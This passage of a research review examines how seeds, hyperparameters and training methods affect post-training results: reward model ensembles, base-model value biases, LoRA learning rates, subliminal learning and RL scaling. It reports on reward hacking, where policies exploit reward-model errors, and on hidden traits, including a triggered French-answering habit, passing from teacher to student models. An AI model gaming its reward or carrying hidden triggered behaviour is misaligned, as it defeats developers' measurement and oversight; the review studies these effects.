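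Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, because the highest-scoring response is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. If the responses' true values and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the top response's apparent advantage over the average response is error.

Training also changes which responses the reward model scores. It learned from comparisons of other models' responses, but the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post after every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. Measured agreement between reward models therefore applies only to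 the kind of responses used to measure it.

### What an ensemble can and cannot remove

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. Its benefit depends on which errors the members share. Suppose an error has three independent parts: one common to all reward models trained on the data, with variance S, one from the pretraining run, with variance P, and one from the fine-tuning run, with variance F. The error variance is then

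- one reward model: S + P + F
- average of five that share a pretraining run: S + P + F/5
- average of five from different pretraining runs: S + P/5 + F/5

If each part has variance 1, the total variances are 3, 2.2 and 1.4. Adding more members from new pretraining runs brings the total closer to 1 but never below it, because averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes.

Some methods of combining scores, such as taking the median or the minimum, require a common scale. Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. They tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. The choice made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

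In best-of-n selection, the ensembles performed in the order that the formulas predict. A larger T5 reward model compared the selected responses with ordinary ones from the same language model. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among 64 summaries, the selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. For replies, with 32 candidates, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. On summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models (85.3% against 85.0%), so a bigger reward model can help as much as an ensemble.

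Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for the resulting summaries when the KL penalty weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Size of the reward models | One reward model | Five with different fine-tuning seeds | Five with different pretraining seeds |
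|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

A weaker penalty lets the policy gain more reward from the model it trains on. If the outside score falls at the same time, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, which is known as reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. With the smallest reward models, this happened even with an ensemble. At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble with different pretraining seeds still improved. At 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble scored the same, although the policies may have moved different distances from the start. The scores have no error bars, so small differences may be noise.

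The outside judge in this table may also be too generous, since it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons using PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, as the judge. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's. For the best of 32 replies, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

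The team then looked for errors that all members of an ensemble shared, and found several:

- Training for helpfulness raised the share of replies formatted as lists to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, about 8% of replies were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Training on Reddit summaries roughly doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the post. In the data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
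- Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

The lists are the most revealing case, since nothing obvious in the comparisons would lead the reward models to score them higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members of an ensemble disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from those data. Agreement among retrained reward models is therefore evidence that a score is robust to the seed, but weak evidence that it is right.

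Coste and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion, that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimisation. However, they used preference labels generated by a model and did not compare ensembles from different pretraining runs.

### Raw scores and score differences

Comparison data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so retraining should change raw scores more than it changes the difference between two responses' scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024, later revised) measured both in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, using ten reward models and four sets of comparisons from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. For each comparison, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the preferred response's score and of its lead over the rejected response. The scores run from 1 to 20.

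| Comparisons | Mean variance: raw score | Mean variance: score difference | Median variance: raw score | Median variance: score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On chat, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2.37. If the scores varied independently and by the same amount, it would be about 8.4, twice the variance of one score. The smaller figure implies a correlation of about 0.72 between the scores. On reasoning, the implied correlation is 0.99. Most of the variation in raw scores is therefore a shared offset that cancels when a developer compares two responses to one prompt.

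The experiment's design explains part of this pattern. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues describe as independently trained share everything except their output layer. The team first trained one reward model from Google's Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers and trained all ten for another half pass over the data. The shared network turns a response into a list of 2,048 numbers, z, and output layer i computes the score as wᵢ · z, where wᵢ is that layer's own list of 2,048 weights.

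For responses a and b, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on wᵢ · (z_a − z_b), so training adjusts wᵢ only in directions in which the responses differ, apart from the slight weight decay the team also applied. Whatever z_a and z_b have in common adds the same amount to both scores and so never affects the loss. That amount depends largely on the layer's starting weights and can differ widely between layers. If two responses have very similar z, as may be the case in the reasoning set, each of the ten layers must give them similar scores.

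Banerjee and colleagues infer from the remaining variance that the ten models can disagree about which response is better. This is plausible, but the variance alone cannot establish it, because disagreement also depends on the average size of one response's lead over the other. On chat, the lead has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a lead that averages 6 points would almost never change sign, while one that averages 1 point often would. The share of comparisons on which the models pick different winners would measure the disagreement directly.

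Eisenstein's models disagreed when fine-tuned with different seeds, which suggests that retraining the whole network would probably produce larger differences. A later paper by the same team, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), describes an ensemble built in the same way and reports the same lowest median variance, 3.81. The ensemble appears to be the same one, so this result does not count as a replication.

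Even this limited kind of disagreement can help in training. In the revised 2024 paper, the team centred each response's score within its prompt and divided it by the variance across an ensemble, so that a high score counts for less when the members disagree about it. The ensemble had twenty output layers on a small Llama model and averaged only 58.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary scores and with weighted ones, then used a separate reward model to measure the probability that the trained policy was worse than the starting one. This probability was 28% to 64% with ordinary scores, depending on how far the policy could move, and 5% to 7% with weighted scores. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, it was 16% to 38% with ordinary scores and 15% to 25% with weighted ones. Coste and colleagues had proposed subtracting a multiple of the variance from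 the score, but this barely helped.

### Values inherited from the base model

Unlike changing the seed, switching to another company's base model changes both the architecture and the source of the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues studied the effect of the choice of base model on ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench in September 2025. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 series.

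Researchers gave the reward models 54 prompts that ask for a one-word answer. Half ask for the best thing, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half for the worst. The models scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had built to identify two kinds of value, agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). The researchers compared the words' ranks because the raw scores have no common baseline.

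On prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts about the worst thing, as expected if the ranks reflect values and not just a general tendency to score some words highly. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43. Two normal distributions that far apart overlap by about 84%.

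The preference is relative, however, because both groups of models favoured communion over agency in their ten highest-scoring words from the whole shared vocabulary. On average, Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

Results were less consistent with a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score these words in general rather than the models' values.

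This comparison of ten public models is not a controlled experiment. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, so base model and size are partly confounded. Several models also come from the same developers. There are only 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of four and six, so a permutation test that treats each model as one observation cannot give a p-value below about 0.005. Some of the paper's p-values are below 0.001, so those tests must also count prompts as separate observations. Their results are stronger evidence about these ten models than about Llama and Gemma reward models in general.

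The base models supply independent evidence. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. The formula for the optimal policy allows this, since solving it for the reward gives

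r(x, y) = c(x) + (1/β) × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x))

This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. On its own, the logarithm can be enormous for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers replaced it with

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a word. To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring word was "Freedom", and the lowest apart from a formatting mark was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. A quirk of one pretraining seed would be unlikely to recur at so many sizes, so the cause is more likely something that each family's models share, such as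 training data or methods.

### How much preference data it takes to change them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using LoRA with the same data and hyperparameters for both. They trained on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and on samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600. The words whose scores changed most were the ones the initial bias predicts. The Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama version raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

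The number of comparisons affected the final gap, while their source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure applies only to this pair of base models and these two kinds of value. The team also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, whose reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its gap from the other two persisted even with the most data, and on Skywork its bias did not shrink during training.

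Another pair of reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too. (Value preferences also depend on the post-training method applied to the language model itself.)

The team used fixed seeds for all its own runs, and neither the main text nor the appendices report repeats with new ones. Each point on the curve of gap against data therefore comes from one Llama run and one Gemma run, and it is unknown how much the gap would change if the same pair were trained again. Separately trained public reward models and the base models themselves also show the direction of the bias, but the estimate of 100,000 comparisons rests on these runs alone. The gap that appears to close at 106,000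 could remain with another seed or another sample of the same size.

The number of training updates also grew with the amount of data. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so the smallest made about 1,600 updates and the largest about 13,000. Repeating each size with several seeds, and training on one small dataset for as many updates as the largest run, would show whether new comparisons or more training closes the gap.

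### Overoptimisation curves

In five of the nine comparisons in the reinforcement-learning table, the outside score fell when a weaker penalty let the policy move further from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described such declines mathematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people measure true quality at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then trained a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure real progress.

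With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold score as

- best-of-n selection: d × (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation holds it back (this is not the β of the KL penalty). The same two forms fitted proxies of many sizes, but the coefficients changed with proxy size, so the curve kept its shape while its height and turning point varied.

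A developer needs the coefficients to know when to stop optimizing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain is 1.25. Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to d = 5, which quadruples the divergence to 25 and doubles the gain to 2.5. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives a divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, so in this example it would stop short of either peak.

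The turning point also depends on the judge. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, scores for policies trained on the same reward models declined more with PaLM 2 as the judge than with T5. A curve fitted to one gold model describes that model's scores, and its peak may be too late if the gold and proxy models share errors.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) account for the amount of preference data, which affects how accurate the proxy is to begin with. They use information theory to derive an upper limit on performance and prove that a particular procedure can reach it. Their tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variance, fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and held across model sizes, noise levels and two ways of optimising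 against the proxy. This is good evidence that the functional form is stable, but weaker evidence about the coefficients, because a formula can fit every curve closely even if the coefficients differ from curve to curve.

The horizontal axis, KL divergence, can itself be hard to measure. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for policies and reward models of several sizes, but some of the stored KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Their original processing could not be fully reconstructed, and the paper explicitly declines to present the plots as a fitted law.

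A close fit to one proxy's curve does not show how much the curve would vary between seeds. In the T5 experiments, reward models from different pretraining runs had nearly the same accuracy, but gains measured by one were only about three-quarters to four-fifths as large when measured by another. Two proxies that differ only in seed could therefore have different values of α and β, and a stopping point chosen from the first proxy's curve could come too late for the second. Fitting the curve separately for several retrained proxies would measure that risk.

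## Experiments that change hyperparameters and training methods

A learning rate can be wrong for a model, whereas no random seed is better than another in principle. Hyperparameter sweeps show which results came from a badly chosen setting and which remain after tuning.

### Learning rate and batch size in supervised fine-tuning

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. With LoRA at rank 64, they tried four batch sizes from 8 to 64 and five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003. A smaller set of runs used full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

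In the LoRA runs, the dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variance in the final loss on held-out data, while batch size and learning rate explained at most 7% each. The dataset also explained 69% to 88% of the variance in improvement over the untrained model, a measure that takes into account that some text is harder to predict even before training. Loss fell steadily as models got larger, and Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses.

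Variance shares like these depend on the range of settings in the sweep. The number of tokens trained on per example differed by a factor of about 20 across the datasets, so the choice of dataset could have a large effect. The team excluded 38 of the 720 LoRA runs, all at the highest learning rate, because they did no better than the untrained model. Including them would have raised the learning rate's share, so the result means that the learning rate matters little among rates that work. The seeds were fixed, so the sweep does not show how these effects compare with training variance.

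The best LoRA learning rate was about 0.001 in both families and at every size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Using 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. (A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is computed with natural logarithms, and 0.01 nats corresponds to a 1% change in the probability of a typical token.) For a 30-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, 0.001 was also the best rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. But the highest usable rate depended on size. At 0.003, the largest Llama model did not beat its starting point in any of the 16 combinations.

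When each method used its own best learning rate, full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss.

Changing the learning rate can reverse the result of a comparison. O'Neill and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with one that decays along a cosine curve, using six pairs of runs at each rate. At 0.0001, the constant rate gave a lower loss in all six pairs, by 0.0175 nats on average. At 0.0003, the losses were nearly equal. At 0.001, the decaying rate gave a lower loss in all six pairs, by 0.0448 nats, and at 0.003 the constant-rate runs became unstable and ended with a loss about 2 nats higher. A decaying schedule spends much of the run below its starting rate, which helps if that rate is high and slows training if it is low.

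A model's behaviour can change even when its loss is stable. Within a single model, dataset and recipe, lower loss usually went with better scores from the task's own automated judge, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. However, loss did not correctly rank models from different families. Training for more than about two epochs did not improve judged quality and made the models worse at following general instructions.

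### How the best learning rate depends on LoRA rank

LoRA usually multiplies its add-on BAx by a fixed number m, so it adds mBAx to a layer's output. Many programs set m = α/r, where r is the rank and α is another hyperparameter. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate η should change with r.

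Suppose that A starts at random values and B at zero. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves every weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. After a few steps:

1. Each entry of B is about η in size.
2. Each of the r entries of Ax has changed by about ηn, because it adds up n inputs and the changes to A reinforce one another.
3. Multiplying by B adds up r such products, so the output changes by about m × r × η × ηn = m r n η².

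Training goes well when this change is neither tiny nor enormous. Keeping it constant requires η to be proportional to 1/√(m r n), which gives different rules for different conventions:

| Starting values | Multiplier m | Best learning rate as rank grows |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | 1 (α = r) | Falls as 1/√r |
| A random, B zero | 1/r (α fixed) | Stays the same |
| B random, A zero | 1 | Stays the same, close to the best rate for full fine-tuning |

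The last row needs a separate calculation because B is already large in that case, so changes to A directly affect the output through B. The theory covers only a heavily simplified case, with one trained layer, one training example and a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, but sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B still showed all three patterns.

The formula also predicts a lower best learning rate for wider models, but only by a factor of 1.6 between Qwen3 models of width 2,048 and 5,120. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates about threefold apart, so their finding of a constant best rate is compatible with this small decline.

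Researchers who keep α fixed can compare ranks fairly safely at one learning rate. Setting α equal to the rank is also common. The best learning rate should then fall 16-fold between rank 1 and rank 256, so a single rate will be much too low for some ranks or much too high for others.

### An inverted U that disappears after tuning

Subliminal learning, described by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, a developer tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. The developer discards every output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tunes a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats, but it often begins to name the cat as its favourite animal.

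Nief and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank while keeping the learning rate fixed and found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tuned the learning rate separately at each rank. With this tuning, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased.

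With one learning rate shared across ranks, students seemed to acquire the trait best at a middle rank because poor tuning at low ranks combined with a real decline at high ranks. Feng and colleagues set α equal to the rank, so by the rule for the best learning rate, low ranks needed a much higher rate than the shared one. At the shared rate, low-rank students had barely moved towards the trait by the end of training. High-rank students acquired little of the trait at any learning rate when the dataset was small.

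The corrected curve also depends on how the learning rate was chosen. Feng and colleagues picked the rate that produced the most transfer at each rank, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. This shows how much transfer is possible, but a developer who doesn't know about the hidden trait would more likely pick the rate with the lowest held-out loss. With that rule, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but stayed low at every rank for owls and dogs. The four-animal comparison used one seed and 40 answers per student, so small differences between neighbouring ranks could be noise. The reproduction of the inverted U used three seeds.

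The amount of data matters even more. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the trait transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank tested, with little difference between ranks. Repeating 10,000 sequences for up to 40 epochs did not have the same effect, as the higher ranks still showed less transfer than after two epochs on 25,800.

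These results contradict the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues propose instead that anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions strengthens the transfer, including a low rank. They tested this by penalising large weights in high-rank students. In one set of runs with 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student named the cat 0% of the time without the penalty and about 80% of the time with it. This is good evidence that a low rank is not essential, but the simplicity explanation is still a hypothesis.

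Some inverted U's remain after the learning rate is tuned at each rank. In another experiment with this tuning, the teacher had a hidden habit of answering in French whenever a question contained a female name. The habit transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at ranks 1 and 2. It needed about three independent directions of change in the teacher's weights, more than a rank-1 student has. For a preference for an animal, one or two directions accounted for most of the effect. When the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its internal activity instead of an instruction, transfer was flat from rank 1 to rank 256. The existence of subliminal learning is therefore much better established than any general rule about which rank transfers most.

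Disagreements over the optimiser have a similar explanation. One team argued that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but two others found that plain stochastic gradient descent works. Feng and colleagues trained a rank-8 student with plain gradient descent for 4,500 steps. The student acquired the preference from 100,000 different sequences but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times, so a researcher could reach either conclusion depending on the dataset.

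### Opinion mixtures across five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared different training methods on the same unbalanced opinions. They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

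The team trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. They measured a model's agreement with a group by taking the answers that matched either group's majority answer and calculating the share that matched that group's. Amplification means that agreement is further from 50% than the training mixture was. For example, if 70% of the training answers are Democratic and agreement with Democrats is 82%, the amplification is 12 points.

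On questions that the training data covered in different words, all five paths amplified the majority opinion when the models answered directly. Averaged over paths and mixtures, amplification ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points across the nine combinations of model and group attribute (party, education or religion). On questions that training did not cover, agreement also moved towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than the mixture itself, and average amplification ranged from −17.7 to +0.8 points.

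Amplification varied more between training paths than between models or attributes. It was weakest on paths that ended with GRPO, especially SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. For direct answers to covered questions, the direction of the effect therefore holds across training paths and base models, but its size does not. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification shrank so much that agreement roughly matched the mixture.

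Liu and colleagues ran the party experiment with three seeds to measure training variance. The standard deviation of agreement, combined across mixtures, ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points depending on the model and path. Average amplification on the covered party questions was about 12 points for each base model, so seed variation alone is unlikely to explain it. Differences between similar paths are less certain because, at a single mixture, the difference between two runs that each have a standard deviation of 7 points has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The order of the paths may also change when the score uses the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely one.

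The effect appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, in models that had already been through instruction training, and when the data contained up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. But reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the relationship between the mixture and the model's apparent opinions. The models seem to have learned partly to choose low or high option numbers, which makes it hard to interpret the scores as values.

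### Why methods differ in their power to undo a preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference with more training. They began with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought every version to equal agreement when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. When the training sequence included GRPO, some versions did not reach equal agreement whatever the data mixture.

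The objectives of the three methods predict much of this. For a given question, let q be the share of the new training data that favours the Republican answer.

SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its latest data. With q = 50%, the optimum is an even split, whatever the model had learned before.

DPO learns a reward difference of log(q / (1 − q)) between the two answers. As in KL-penalised reinforcement learning, this shifts the starting model's log-odds by that difference divided by β, here the weight of the penalty. With balanced data, log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the optimum is the starting model. If that model gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time, its log-odds are log 99 = 4.6. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, bringing them to zero requires log(q / (1 − q)) = 0.46, or q = 61%. A run that stops before the optimum would need a higher q.

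The same formula shows why DPO can amplify an imbalance so strongly. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, training on data that favour one of them 70% of the time multiplies that answer's odds by exp(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800.

GRPO has a different weakness, because a group of identical answers gives no training signal. If a model gives the minority answer 1% of the time, all eight samples in a group will be the majority answer 92% of the time (0.99⁸). A strong preference therefore removes most of the signal that could correct it, and an earlier DPO stage that makes the model very confident would worsen this.

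GRPO's weak amplification may depend more on the training settings. The runs used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so with a 70% mixture, always giving the majority answer earns the highest average reward. A run that reached this optimum would amplify the imbalance completely, so the weak amplification suggests that these runs stopped well short of it. The learning rate was 0.000005 for DPO and GRPO and 0.0002 for SFT, and the robustness checks did not vary it within a method. More steps or a higher learning rate could change how GRPO ranks against the other methods, both in amplifying opinions and in undoing them.

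Models that reach the same political leaning through different training can respond differently when told to change their answers. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models with neutral scores after two stages of training, those that had been neutral since the first stage changed 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had first leaned Republican or Democratic changed 7% and 5%, respectively.

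Preferences also passed to smaller models that learned only from a Llama teacher's answers to mathematics, knowledge and commonsense questions. The preferences shifted in the same direction for every training path, dataset and student, including students from the Qwen and OLMo families. Transfer through number sequences seems to depend more on a shared base model. When Feng and colleagues trained two students on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent.

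### The ceiling and speed of reinforcement learning

How a training method ranks can depend on how long the run lasts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 processor-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They described the pass rate R on held-out problems after an amount of computation C with a saturating curve:

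R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid and B together describe the speed of learning. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

A recipe with a lower ceiling can look better in a short experiment. Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint after 6,000 hours.

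| Processor-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 18,000 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

An experiment that stopped at 2,000 hours would favour X, and more seeds would only make that ranking look more certain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to runs that differed in one design choice at a time. Some choices moved the ceiling:

- The formula for the loss. Two newer formulas, GSPO and CISPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO, a common variant of GRPO.
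- The numerical precision of the model's last layer. The programs that generate answers and those that update the weights compute slightly different probabilities. Calculating the last layer more precisely reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- The batch size.

Other choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its performance ceiling. When the model kept generating answers while its weights were being updated, it reached a similar ceiling much sooner because processors spent less time idle. Penalties on long answers and the order of the training problems also affected speed more than the ceiling. Two alternatives to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores performed about as well.

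A description of a training method should include its numerical precision. Two teams could run the same algorithm on the same data with the same hyperparameters and still reach different performance ceilings because their software rounds numbers differently.

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. This is strong evidence that the run progressed regularly, but a single run does not show how much the ceiling would change with another seed. The ceiling also applies only to one base model and one set of training problems, since the formula holds both fixed.

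It is hard to separate the ceiling from the speed reliably if a run ends before it levels off. Near its midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line against log C, with slope (A − R₀) × B/4. A total gain of 0.4 with B = 1 gives the same slope as a gain of 0.5 with B = 0.8, so early results may fit both. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the saturating curve with a straight line in log C and found that both fitted its data with an average R² above 0.99. For mathematics and average scores, extrapolations were reliable up to twice the computation used for fitting, but they varied more for coding and planning. Most projects with limited computation never reach the plateau, so their data provide little information about the ceiling.

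### Random rewards and the starting model

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. Shao and colleagues (2026) reported such gains, and other researchers offered competing explanations. One is that the models had already seen the test problems. Another concerns details of GRPO, and a third is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

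Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected text. They saved a set of answers from each checkpoint, gave the answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times, starting both checkpoints from identical LoRA weights each time.

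| Source of the answers | Learner | Accuracy at start | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded was the same for both learners, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the team generated the arithmetic problems itself.

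The evidence that the learner matters, however, comes mainly from the comparison that used answers from mid-training. Removing the best run there still leaves average gains of about 11.7 points for the mid-training learner and 2.3 for the other. With answers from the end of pretraining, the mid-training learner's best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of its average gain. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each.

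Random rewards should produce large differences between seeds. A random reward is equally likely to favour any answer, so its effects largely cancel out when averaged over many runs, but within one run a useful way of answering can become more common by chance and then spread. In ordinary reinforcement learning with random rewards, where models train on their own new answers, the reported final accuracy averaged about 40% over eight runs from the mid-training checkpoint, but the runs fell into two groups that this average describes poorly. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given the overall average, the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%.

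The effect was also unstable between checkpoints. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This pattern fits random rewards helping at a few checkpoints better than it fits a lasting new ability, although Mao and colleagues describe mid-training as a stage at which the model can teach itself. Their graphs often show the best result across seeds, which overstates what a typical run achieves. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, which training with random rewards is meant to avoid using.

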